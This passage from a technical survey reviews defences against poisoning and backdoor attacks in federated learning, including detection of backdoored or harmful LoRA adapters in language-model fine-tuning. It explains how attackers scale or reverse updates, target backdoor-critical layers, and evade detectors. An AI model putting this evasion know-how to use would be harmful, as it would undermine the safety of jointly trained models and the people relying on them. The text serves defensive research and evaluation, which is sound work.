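The main tests are weak evidence that fragments of an update can reveal a backdoor. Each malicious client multiplied its update by ten, which makes every fragment ten times as large, and Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the whole update was enough to identify these attackers. When attackers enlarged their updates less, ARIBA missed some of them. Mi and colleagues point out that those attacks hardly worked, but a client that takes part in many rounds can build up a backdoor without enlarging its updates.

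They also report that 79% to 95% of the outlying fragments came from attackers. By their formula, this figure could not exceed 50%, because the server marks twice as many fragments as five clients have. They did not vary the poisoned share or how heterogeneous the data was.

### The shape of an update

The tests above look for unusual changes in particular places. A server can also measure how a layer's changes are distributed, regardless of which weights they affect. To do this, it writes the layer's update as a matrix with one row per output and one column per input.

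Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, where each pattern's rows are all multiples of one list of numbers. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns. The matrix with rows (3, 3) and (−3, −3) is a single pattern, so its singular values are 6 and 0. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of two equally strong patterns, so its singular values are 3 and 3.

Two measures describe how concentrated the singular values σ are. The top singular-value share is the largest value divided by the sum of all of them. Spectral entropy takes every value's share into account:

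$$q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} q_i \log q_i$$

Dividing by log *r*, where *r* is the number of singular values, keeps *H* between 0 (a single pattern) and 1 (all patterns equally strong). Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have a top share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.58, while values of 4, 3 and 3 have a top share of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.99.

The last-layer gradient suggests why a backdoor might affect these measures. One example changes every class's weights by a multiple of the same *h*, so its update has a single pattern. Triggered examples that share a label and some features should add up to nearly the same pattern, raising the top share and lowering the entropy. But an honest client whose photographs are nearly all birds could produce a similar result.

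Kurtosis describes the sizes of individual entries rather than patterns among them. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. Five 1s and five −1s have a kurtosis of 1, while eight 0s, a 2 and a −2 have a kurtosis of 3.2/0.64, or 5. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and some software subtracts this 3 from the result. A high value means a few weights account for much of the change, as one would expect if a backdoor altered only a few weights strongly.

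Evidence for spectral measures varies with the attack. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested FedMAST, a defence that combines many measurements, and found that spectral evidence flagged 89% of the updates from one backdoor attack and none from another. FedMAST's spectral score rises when an update is less concentrated than others, which is the opposite of what the last-layer argument predicts. A server should therefore not assume which way a backdoor will move the measure.

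*GradSentry* (2026) uses spectral entropy to find poisoned examples in language-model training data. It needs a separate gradient for each example, but a federated server receives only the combined result. *SpectralKrum* (2025) instead compares updates with the main directions of past changes to the shared model. It did not consistently outperform simpler rules in defending against label flipping, because the malicious updates looked spectrally like honest ones.

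### How well an update compresses

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which introduces small errors. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these errors to compare clients. In its method, CRAFT, the server compresses and decompresses each update itself, because a malicious client could send false measurements.

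As a simplified example, suppose a compressor rounds (3.2, 4.1, 0.3) to (3, 4, 0) and reduces its size from 12 bytes to 3. The five measurements are:

| Measurement | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distortion | Length of the error divided by length of the update | 0.072 |
| Cosine similarity | Angle between the update before and after | 0.998 |
| Mean squared error | Average squared error per entry | 0.047 |
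| Sparsity change | Increase in the share of entries near zero | 0.33 |
| Compression ratio | Original size divided by compressed size | 4 |

CRAFT finds the region where a majority of clients have similar measurements and gives clients less weight the further they are from it. Shome and Eiers tested it mainly on evenly divided data, with nine of 25 clients malicious. They studied six untargeted attacks and excluded backdoors. CRAFT had the best final accuracy in seven of 18 dataset-attack combinations and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others.

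Two experiments used a Dirichlet split to study heterogeneous data, with attacks designed to pass distance tests. In one, the separation between malicious and honest measurements fell from about 7.0 to 4.0 when α was lowered from 1.0 to 0.3. In the other, the separation was 9.16 at α = 1.0, 2.89 at 0.5 and 5.12 at 0.3. Malicious clients still received less than 2% of the total weight in every case, compared with 36% under plain averaging.

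### Gradient ascent under the same measurements

One step of gradient ascent reverses an update, which leaves its singular values and kurtosis unchanged, so an ascent client can send an update with a normal shape. The server also can't use the top share, spectral entropy or kurtosis to detect that an update has been enlarged, because none of them depends on the update's length.

After several steps, the update's shape can differ because later steps grow larger and may dominate it. This could concentrate the change in fewer patterns, depending on the data and the network.

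Compression measurements on a single update have the same weakness as the other shape measures if the compressor treats positive and negative numbers alike and scales its tolerance to the update. Multiplying the update by −10 would then change only the mean squared error, making it 100 times as large. CRAFT avoids part of this problem by first subtracting the median of all clients' updates for each weight, so a reversed update no longer has the same shape as an honest one.

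Of the attacks tested against CRAFT, the closest to gradient ascent reverses and enlarges the average honest update. With this attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 54.1% under CRAFT and 10.0% under plain averaging, which is no better than guessing. Mean squared error accounted for 54% of the separation between malicious and honest clients, and sparsity change for only 7%. Much of the signal may therefore come from the size of the reversed update, which a test of update length could also measure.

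In the last layer, ascent pushes a class's bias in the opposite direction to honest training. If the honest client with 90% birds used ascent instead, its first step from an untrained model would change the "bird" bias by −0.57 instead of +0.57. In the simple example, a client with equal numbers of each class would show no change at first. But ascent can amplify any small imbalance, because a class that the model predicts too often gains bias, which makes the model predict it even more often. One strongly raised class may therefore result from either gradient ascent or a backdoor.

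None of these studies compared gradient ascent and backdoors on the same measurements. Shome and Eiers studied only untargeted attacks, while the papers on last-layer weights and kernel fragments covered backdoors or label flipping.

### Which layers carry a backdoor

A model can learn a backdoor without much change to its last layer. Suppose the last layer already outputs "bird" when a feature for wings is strong. If an earlier layer learns to activate that feature whenever the trigger appears, the model will output "bird" using its existing last-layer weights. Ordinary training usually changes all layers at once, but an attacker who controls the training program doesn't have to train this way.

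Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, found that a small subset of layers accounts for most of a model's vulnerability. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that copying a few such layers from a backdoored model into a clean one transfers the backdoor at similar strength. Both papers describe attacks that use this finding to get past existing defences.

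The layers that matter can depend on the network and the trigger. ARIBA worked with every convolutional layer that Mi and colleagues tried, but it separated attackers best in the middle of the network. The spectral evidence used to detect one of the attacks on FedMAST also came from middle and late layers before the final one. Subramanian and colleagues cite another 2026 defence, FedSurrogate, that is built around critical layers.

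A server should therefore compare each layer across clients, not just the last one. The last layer is enough only if clients train nothing else, as in the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis.

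## Comparing clients with one another and over time

Honest clients train for the same task, so an update far from all the others may come from an attacker. They also hold different data, so several nearly identical updates may come from attackers who share a goal.

In Krum, a robust aggregation rule that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in 2017, the server assumes that *f* of its *n* clients are malicious. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates, then uses only the update with the lowest total. In FoolsGold, the server adds up each client's updates over the rounds, compares the sums by cosine similarity and gives little weight to clients that closely resemble another client.

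### When the two rules disagree

Suppose seven honest clients and three attackers send updates of length 1. The data is heterogeneous, so any two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The attackers train the same backdoor, and their updates have a similarity of 0.98 to one another and 0.1 to the honest ones. The squared distance between two updates of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which gives 1.8 between honest clients and 0.04 between attackers. With *f* = 3, Krum adds up the five smallest distances:

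- Honest client: 5 × 1.8 = 9.0
- Attacker: 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 1.8 = 5.5

Krum picks an attacker's update and discards every honest one. If Multi-Krum kept the seven updates with the lowest totals, it would include all three attackers and only four honest clients, raising the attackers' share from 30% to 43%. FoolsGold handles this case well. In a simplified version, the server weights each client by 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. Honest clients then get 0.9 each and attackers 0.02 each, so the attackers have about 1% of the total weight.

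The table adds three other cases, including colluding clients that send nearly the same gradient-ascent update.

| Similarity between honest clients | What the three attackers send | Krum total, honest | Krum total, attacker | Attackers' weight, simplified FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The same backdoor | 9.0 | 5.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | Colluding ascent, similarity −0.1 to honest updates | 9.0 | 6.7 | 1% |
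| 0.9 | Colluding ascent, similarity −0.9 to honest updates | 1.0 | 11.5 | 8% |
| 0.9 | Separate random noise | 1.0 | 10.0 | 81% |

Krum works when honest updates lie close together. FoolsGold relies on honest updates differing from one another and the attackers' updates being alike. In the last row, FoolsGold gives the honest clients almost no weight because their updates are similar. It would also penalise two honest clinics with almost the same patients, and it cannot detect a lone attacker, whose updates do not resemble any other client's.

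Krum can fail on heterogeneous data even if it picks an honest client, because one client's update reflects only that client's data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) tested Krum on CIFAR-10 photographs with 200 clients and very uneven data. When 10% of the clients reversed their gradients, the model's accuracy was 19% under Krum and 66% under the paper's method.

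### How alike backdoor updates are

Attackers who share a trigger don't necessarily send near-identical updates, since each also trains on its own ordinary data. The mixture formula for backdoors gives an estimate. As before, *r* is the poisoned share and *k* the length of the trigger gradient relative to the clean one. Assume that the attackers' trigger gradients are identical and at right angles to their clean gradients, and that the clean gradients of any two clients have a cosine similarity of *c*. The similarity between two attackers is then:

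$$\frac{(1-r)^2 c + r^2 k^2}{(1-r)^2 + r^2 k^2}$$

With *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.2, two attackers have a similarity of 0.15 for *k* = 1, 0.42 for *k* = 3 and 0.78 for *k* = 7. At *k* = 3, an attacker's similarity to an honest client falls only from 0.1 to 0.08. Comparing attackers with each other can therefore reveal a backdoor that would not show up when comparing them with honest clients. The advantage is much smaller on evenly divided data, where the similarity at *k* = 3 is 0.94 between two attackers and 0.9 between two honest clients. It also decreases once the shared model has learned the backdoor and the trigger gradient shrinks.

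Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, built a defence on this likeness, as FedGrad did with class sums. The server takes each client's last-layer update, reduces it to two dimensions with principal component analysis and sorts the clients into two clusters. It treats the cluster whose members are more alike as suspect, regardless of its size. A separate filter compares each client with its own past. Finally, the server adds up the signs of the remaining updates at each weight. Where positive and negative signs nearly balance, it moves the weight in the opposite direction to the average.

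In the main tests, six of 20 clients were malicious, the server drew ten clients per round and the data was evenly divided. On photographs of clothing, the attack success rate was 100% under plain averaging, 39.5% under FoolsGold and 3.6% under STAR-FL. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 77.5%, 71.3% and 4.1%. STAR-FL lowered main-task accuracy by about two percentage points on the clothing photographs and almost six on CIFAR-10. FoolsGold's weak results are unsurprising because honest clients also send similar updates when the data is evenly divided.

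These results don't show that the uniform cluster contained the attackers. Tabassum and Wu tested the parts separately with two malicious clients among the 20:

| Parts in use | Attack success, clothing | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness clusters | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Comparison with own past | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Both filters | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Sign rule only | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| All three | 2.3% | 3.2% |

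The sign rule stopped the backdoor about as well as the filters did, even though it doesn't identify attackers. When the server randomly draws ten of 20 clients, two of whom are attackers, it selects both attackers in only 24% of rounds. In the other rounds it has no pair of attackers to compare, so similarity between attackers probably doesn't explain the low success rates in the first row. The paper evaluates the finished model but doesn't measure how many malicious and honest clients each filter flagged.

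On heterogeneous data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 30% malicious clients, attack success under STAR-FL rose to 20.1% on the clothing dataset and 13.0% on CIFAR-10. Tabassum and Wu attribute this to malicious updates becoming more diverse when the attackers' data differs. They do, but by the formula above, honest updates should become even more diverse. A more likely cause is that honest clients with the same few classes also send similar updates, so the clustering groups clients by their data instead of by the trigger.

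### Comparing the models' outputs

A server can add each update to the model it sent out and examine how the resulting models behave. Two clients' models may classify photographs in much the same way even when their updates are at right angles. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares clients by how their models behave instead of by their weights.

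The server runs every client's model on 100 clean test examples from each class. For each model, it measures the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the outputs for every pair of examples. With ten classes, this gives 499,500 distances per client. The server compares two clients by the Pearson distance (1 minus the correlation) between their lists of distances.

As a small example, take one photograph each of a car, a truck and a bird:

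| Client | Car and truck | Car and bird | Truck and bird | Pearson distance from client A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.46 |

Clients A and B rank and space the pairs identically, so the distance between the two clients is zero. Client C's model has moved cars closer to birds. A backdoor that makes the model label cars as birds might cause this shift even on photographs without the trigger.

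The server flags clients by their local outlier factor, which compares the density of clients around a client's neighbours with the density around the client itself. A value near 1 is normal, and the usual limit is 1.5. After removing the flagged clients, the server recalculates the factors, because two attackers can make each other look less isolated. Like Krum, this method assumes that honest clients form a dense group and malicious ones lie outside it.

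Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three image and two text collections with ten clients, zero to four of them malicious. When the attackers poisoned their data in a single round, the method missed on average no malicious clients on evenly distributed data and 0.6% on heterogeneous data, with false alarm rates of 1.4% and 1.6%. An earlier detector, which scores updates by how well a neural network can reconstruct them, had false alarm rates of 23% and 25%, partly because it flags every client with an above-average reconstruction error. When four of the ten clients attacked in every round, the new method kept the attack success rate below 5% on all five collections.

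These are the strongest detection figures among the client comparisons in this section, but the test conditions helped. On images, attackers trained for ten passes and honest clients for five, which probably moved the malicious models further from the rest. The heterogeneous split, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, was milder than many. The method sets one of its limits from the distances between honest clients in early rounds, which assumes that attackers wait until later. The server also needs clean, labelled examples of the task, which it may not have if the training data is private.

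### Predicting a client's next update

If a server can recognise clients across rounds, it can compare each one with its own past. In FLDetector, a method from 2022, the server predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and suspects clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. A prediction is possible because an honest client's gradient changes smoothly as the shared model moves. For clients that take one step per round, with *H* again the matrix of second derivatives:

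$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx \Delta_t - \eta H (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

In the one-weight model from the discussion of gradient ascent, an honest client at *w* = 2 sends 0.119. If the shared weight then moves to 2.5, the client sends 0.076, so the correction is −0.043. An ascending client sends −0.119 and then −0.076. A server that added the honest correction to the ascending client's first update would predict −0.163, more than twice the size of the second update it receives.

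A client that labels the same example falsely in every round sends −0.881 and then −0.924. The predicted correction is again −0.043, which matches the change exactly, so the client looks honest. The curvature is the same for both labels in this model but not in larger ones, where steady data poisoning should still be more predictable than fresh noise. A consistency test therefore detects some attacks because they are erratic, and it can miss a persistent one.

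STAR-FL's history filter uses a simpler prediction, a running average of the client's updates:

$$R_t = \beta R_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\Delta_t$$

For each client, the server measures the cosine similarity between the new update Δ*_t* and *R_t*, a running average meant to predict that update. It then groups clients with similar scores and suspects the smaller group. However, *R_t* already includes Δ*_t*, which raises the score. If β is 0.5 and the new update is at right angles to an equally long past average, the score is 0.71 instead of 0. In the first round there are no past updates, so every client scores exactly 1.

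The attackers in the main tests poisoned their data only in every third round, which is the kind of inconsistency this filter can detect. Tabassum and Wu also report that attack success stayed below 5% when attackers were tuned to avoid the complete method, but the sign rule may account for that. They write that the server removes clients that both filters flag, but their printed algorithm removes clients that either filter flags, which would normally exclude more honest clients.

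### Short and long histories

Averaging a client's updates over several rounds reduces the random variation in them. Suppose each update has a persistent part one third as long as the noise that changes each round. Two updates from this client then have a cosine similarity of 0.1. If the server compares averages of three updates, the similarity rises to 0.25, and with averages of 36 it reaches 0.8. But the effect of unusual data also persists, so a longer history makes an honest client with unusual data stand out more too.

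Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, used two kinds of history in a method called MUD-HoG. The short history is the average of a client's last three updates, and the long history is the sum of all its updates so far. They wanted to separate attackers from unreliable clients, meaning honest clients with some poor data, such as blurred photographs from a cheap camera. The server tests for one behaviour at a time and removes the attackers it finds before the next test:

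1. **Sign flipping.** The server takes the median of all short histories, weight by weight, and flags every client whose short history has a negative cosine similarity to it.
2. **Noise.** It clusters the remaining short histories. Clients that add noise and unreliable clients should both fall into the smaller group. It then sorts that group by distance from the median of the larger one, finds the widest gap and flags the clients beyond it, since deliberate noise should move an update further than poor data.
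3. **Label flipping.** It divides the remaining clients into two clusters by their long histories and flags the smaller cluster, because clients that push toward the same false label drift the same way round after round.
4. **Unreliable data.** It compares the remaining short histories with their median by direction and again divides clients at the widest gap. It keeps the clients on the far side at half weight, since they may hold examples that nobody else has.

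The order matters because each kind of attacker would distort the later tests. Sign-flipped updates, for example, could form the smaller cluster in the third test and leave the label flippers among the honest clients.

Gupta and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits and clothing among 40 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 and trained for 40 rounds. In one set of runs, three clients flipped signs, three added noise, five flipped labels and three were unreliable. MUD-HoG identified the sign flippers and noise senders in round 4, the earliest round possible, the label flippers between rounds 4 and 6, and the unreliable clients in round 5 or 6. The shares of rounds in which it flagged the attackers imply that it kept flagging all 11 until the end.

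On digits, raising the share of malicious clients from 12.5% to 47.5% lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Krum's accuracy fluctuated, and so did FoolsGold's, as one would expect when only some of the attackers are alike.

Gupta and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate for honest clients, and every run contained all the behaviours they tested for. This matters because the third test always produces two clusters, so it would flag the smaller one even in a federation without label flippers. The fourth test has the same problem, since any set of distances has a widest gap, but a mistake there only halves an honest client's weight.

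They did not test backdoors. A backdoor client also has a persistent goal, so the part of its updates that trains the trigger should accumulate in the long history until the shared model learns the backdoor. Their tests don't show whether this part would accumulate faster than the differences caused by honest clients having different data.

### Reversed gradients and backdoors side by side

Most studies of client comparisons cover either sabotage or backdoors. Parsa and colleagues plotted both under the same conditions, using a method called FedLAW in which the server learns how much weight to give each client. The clients first send their gradients, and the server makes a trial step with the current weights. The clients then report their losses and gradients on the trial model. For each client *i*, the server calculates:

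$$h_i = a_i + \beta\left(\alpha \left\langle g_i, \sum_j a_j \tilde g_j \right\rangle - \tilde f_i\right)$$

Here *a* is the clients' current weights in the average, *g* is the gradients on the old model, and *g̃* and *f̃* are the gradients and losses on the trial model. The step sizes α and β control how fast the model and the client weights change. A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the weighted average and loses weight if its loss is high. The server keeps a fixed number of clients with the highest values, sets the other clients' weights to zero and rescales the remaining weights, with a cap on each. Since *a_i* is part of the next value, a client's earlier behaviour still affects its weight.

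The two attacks affect different terms. A client that reverses its gradient can still report the normal loss on its clean data, so only the agreement term counts against it. A backdoor client's loss is high because the model doesn't yet give its triggered examples the false label, and its gradient may also conflict with the average. Suppose the values are:

| Client | Agreement | Loss | Agreement minus loss |
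|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Reversed gradient | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| Backdoor | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.47 |

A server that used only the losses would reject the backdoor client but could not tell the reversed gradient from an honest one.

The experiment trained a small network on handwritten digits for 100 rounds with ten clients, four of them malicious. Separate runs tested reversed gradients, a backdoor, label flipping and a combined attack. In every run, the honest clients' weights soon settled and the malicious clients' weights fell toward zero. A variant that used only losses also removed the attackers eventually, but took longer, especially with reversed gradients and the combined attack.

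This supports the explanation that reversed gradients are detectable mainly from the direction of the update, while poisoned data is also detectable from the loss. It does not establish that one attack can be detected sooner than the other. According to the paper's analysis, both kinds of attacker should score below honest clients immediately, and only those who also report false losses should keep their weight for longer. The runs also do not test gradient ascent over many local steps, because the reversed gradients amount to sign flipping.

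The setting was also unusual because each image had a 90% chance of going to the group of clients assigned to its digit. With ten clients and ten digits, each group had one client, and about 90% of each client's images showed the same digit. Removing four clients therefore removes about 93% of the images of four digits. Honest clients would be very unlike one another, which makes FedLAW's success more impressive, but results from one small federation learning an easy task aren't enough to tell how often the method would reject honest clients elsewhere. If the server sets the limits to exclude exactly four of ten clients, it will exclude four even when all ten are honest.

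The backdoor result may also depend on when the defence starts, because backdoor clients' losses look normal once the shared model has learned the backdoor.

### Participation, identity and majority

Tests based on history work only if the same clients return. If a server draws 1,000 phones per round from a million, a given phone takes part once in 1,000 rounds on average, so MUD-HoG would need about 3,000 rounds to collect three updates from it. The server would also have to store four vectors per client, which take up about 27 megabytes per client for the digit network with 1.66 million weights. Storing these is easy for 40 hospitals, but a million phones would require 27 terabytes.

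Comparing a client's updates over time also requires a reliable way to identify it when it returns. An attacker who can leave and register again under another name starts with an empty record. An honest client's record can mislead when its data changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or opens a children's ward, because its next updates may differ sharply from the prediction even though it trains as before. Gupta and colleagues assume that attackers attack in every round. An attacker that attacks in a third of the rounds would add only about a third as much to its long history.

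Krum, MUD-HoG and the comparison of outputs also need most clients to be honest, because each treats the largest or densest group as honest. FoolsGold can in principle work when most clients are malicious, if the attackers' updates are more alike than those of the honest clients.

An honest majority among all clients does not guarantee one in every round. In the STAR-FL tests, six of 20 clients were malicious and the server drew ten for each round. At least half of the clients drawn would be malicious in about 7% of rounds.

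## Updates from language-model fine-tuning

Training all of a language model's billions of weights takes more memory than most organisations have. Clients that fine-tune such a model together (train it further on their own texts) therefore usually keep its weights fixed and train a small addition to them, most commonly a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The server receives only the adapters, and several of the earlier measurements work differently on them.

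### What a LoRA client sends

A language model is a stack of layers, each with several large weight matrices. Four of these, the attention matrices, control how the model combines information from different words. LoRA keeps a matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, multiplied by a fixed number *s*:

$$W' = W + sBA$$

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), every client starts the round with the server's *A* and *B*, trains both on its own data and sends them back.

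LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, and each of its attention matrices is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so each contains 131,072 numbers. Adapters on two attention matrices per layer contain 524,288 numbers per layer and 16,777,216 across the model, as many as a single attention matrix. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the same total in *FedGraph*.

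Length and direction are harder to interpret for an adapter's update, because different pairs of *B* and *A* can have the same product. Suppose that both are single numbers, that *s* is 1 and that the shared adapter has *B* = 0 and *A* = 1. One client returns *B* = 2 and *A* = 3, and another returns *B* = 6 and *A* = 1. Both raise the weight by 6, but their adapter updates are (2, 2) and (6, 0), so one is more than twice as long as the other and their cosine similarity is 0.71. Comparing the products instead of the factors avoids this problem but takes more computation. The server also introduces an error if it averages the factors separately, because it gets *B* = 4 and *A* = 2, which raises the weight by 8 instead of 6.

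The tests on class weights in the last layer have no direct counterpart in language-model fine-tuning, because clients normally keep the layer that predicts the next word fixed. Spectral measures also need a new baseline, because an adapter of rank 32 has at most 32 nonzero singular values whatever its training data. Even an honest client's adapter therefore looks concentrated compared with a full-model update.

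### Learning from labelled updates

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied clients that train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attackers use no trigger and want the model to give harmful answers to anyone who asks. The quality of its ordinary answers stays about the same.

Ten clients with 500 examples each fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B for 100 rounds. The honest clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The server drew three clients per round, and each took ten training steps. For harmful test requests, the table shows the share of answers that another language model classified as safe.

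| Malicious clients | Llama, plain averaging | Llama, Safe-FedLLM (shadow version) | Qwen, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8% | – | 96.2% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 77.3% | 66.9% |
| 30% | 14.8% | 77.1% | 44.2% |
| 40% | 7.3% | 75.0% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 75.4% | 24.4% |

On Qwen, the group tested the defence only with 30% malicious clients, and it raised the score from 44.2% to 96.9%. A low score alone is weak evidence of an attack, because Llama scored only 53.9% without any attackers when the honest data came from WildChat, another collection of conversations.

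The defence relies on a linear classifier. It takes the changes to the *B* matrices in the model's first layer, scales them to a total length of 1 and arranges them in a list *x*. It then calculates the probability that the client is malicious:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot x + c)}}$$

The classifier learns the weights *a* and the constant *c* from labelled honest and malicious updates before federated training begins. The adapters have 3.41 million numbers at rank 8, which is consistent with adapting two attention matrices per layer. In that case, the classifier would read 40,960 numbers, about 1% of the adapter. The scaling removes information about an update's length, so the classifier can't detect when a client has enlarged its update.

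Tao and colleagues built three versions of the defense. The first scores the adapter after every local step, which requires information that an ordinary client doesn't send. The second scores only the final update. In the third, each client also trains a separate "shadow" adapter, which the server uses for detection and leaves out of the average. All three give a client less weight in the average when its score is suspicious.

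| Version | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 97–100% | 5–18% |
| Final update | 100% | 3–17% |
| Shadow adapter | 99–100% | 0–0.6% |

These ranges cover Llama with two sources of harmful data, two sources of honest data and four proportions of malicious clients. The percentages are consistent with tests on 60 client updates, the number that 20 rounds produce, so they probably describe only early training.

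The classifier becomes less reliable later in training. As the shared model changes and the learning rate falls, honest and malicious updates both drift away from the classifier's training examples. Precision, the share of flagged updates that are malicious, fell steadily for the first two versions. Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's weight after round 20, so a client that turns malicious in round 21 would keep the good weight it had earned.

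The shadow adapter avoids most of the drift because its training doesn't follow the shared model. It raises the memory needed on the client from 21 to 41 gigabytes. It also works only if clients train it on the same data as the real adapter, which the server cannot verify. The near-perfect detection rates therefore apply to data poisoning, where the client's software still follows instructions.

Older defences did much worse on Llama, but the picture is less clear on Qwen. With 30% malicious clients, the shares of answers judged safe were:

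| Defence | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6% | 59.0% |
| FoolsGold | 18.1% | 61.0% |
| DnC | 16.9% | 67.1% |
| Safe-FedLLM, every step | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Safe-FedLLM, final update | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow adapter | 77.1% | 96.9% |

DnC removes the updates that lie furthest along the direction in which clients differ most. On Qwen, it beat two of the three new versions with this combination of data, but not with the other three combinations.

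The small rounds put the older defences at a disadvantage. Three of the ten clients were malicious and each round drew three, so attackers were in the majority in about 18% of rounds. Krum also has no distances to sum when there are three clients and one attacker, because *n* − *f* − 2 is then zero. The classifier doesn't need an honest majority because it scores each update separately.

The classifier requires advance knowledge of the attack. Tao and colleagues trained it on unused examples from the same datasets as the clients' data, so their results don't show whether it would detect a new kind of harmful data. The classifier also has to start from the same random adapter as the clients, and a server that switches to a different language model must train a new classifier.

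### Spectral statistics of backdoored adapters

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, also used a linear classifier with labelled examples, but to detect backdoors. They wanted to screen adapters that strangers share online. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they calculated five statistics of the product *BA*, giving 20 numbers per adapter: the largest singular value, the length, the top singular-value share, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis. Most of the calculation takes little compute because the nonzero singular values of a rank-16 product equal those of a 16 × 16 matrix computed from *B* and *A*.

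A separate classifier was trained for each of three language models, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The poisoned share was 1%, 3% or 5%, and the trigger was either the meaningless string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". Each classifier correctly labeled all 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters for its model. A classifier with a false alarm rate as high as 6% could still plausibly make no errors on 50 clean adapters.

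No single statistic did as well on every model. The next table shows how often one statistic alone ranks a random backdoored adapter and a random clean one in the right order, averaged over the four matrices. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Largest singular value | Length | Top share | Spectral entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64% | 61% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% | 60% | 80% | 75% | 98% |
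| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 57% | 75% | 82% | 79% |

Length was the weakest statistic on all three models. The shape of the change was more informative than its size, as one would expect if a trigger and a fixed response add one strong pattern to the adapter. A combined measure of how well the two kinds of adapter separate was 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. Changing the rank made less difference than changing the layer.

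The adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning, in which one party trains an adapter from start to finish. The result would apply to federated rounds only if a single update contained enough of the backdoor to change these statistics. That is uncertain when a client takes only ten steps, and less likely once the shared model has learned the backdoor.

After the first round, the server would also have to measure a client's contribution as the new product minus the old one. This difference can have up to twice as many nonzero singular values as an adapter, so a classifier trained on finished adapters wouldn't be suitable. The server would need labelled updates from the same language model, layer and rank, and from a similar stage of training.

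Honest clients' updates would also have to resemble the clean examples, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took from eight public collections. The clean test adapters came from four of the same eight. An honest client whose data consists of near-identical forms might send an unusually concentrated update. Applying the test to the shared adapter after training would avoid some of these problems, but it could only suggest that a backdoor exists, not identify the client that planted it.

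### Comparing clients without labelled examples

A server without labelled attacks can compare clients with one another. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this using normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a language model. These layers have few trainable weights, 266,240 of the 6.7 billion in LLaMA2-7B.

The server keeps each client's latest changes to these weights. For every weight, it finds the median change and the typical distance from that median, then divides each client's change by that distance. A client's score is the median of these ratios. The server also checks whether the round's clients form one group or two, and if there are two, it keeps the one with the lower scores. Allowing one group should avoid the false alarms that MUD-HoG's forced splits could cause, but in the tests, forcing two groups gave nearly the same results.

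The experiments used 200 clients, 20 per round, and trained three small models from scratch. Malicious clients substituted a random token for every token that the model should predict. A token is a word or piece of a word. The measure was perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 200 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

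| Model and data | Best of six other methods | FedLNS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, even | 1,450 | 1,282 |
| GPT-style, heterogeneous | 1,580 | 1,287 |
| BERT-style, even | 726 | 698 |
| BERT-style, heterogeneous | 732 | 658 |
| LLaMA-style, even | 229 | 217 |
| LLaMA-style, heterogeneous | 233 | 220 |

With 40% malicious clients, FedLNS had the best result in every row, but some margins were small and the models performed poorly. Even without attackers, the GPT-style model's perplexity was 1,247 on evenly distributed data. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many malicious and honest clients the server rejected.

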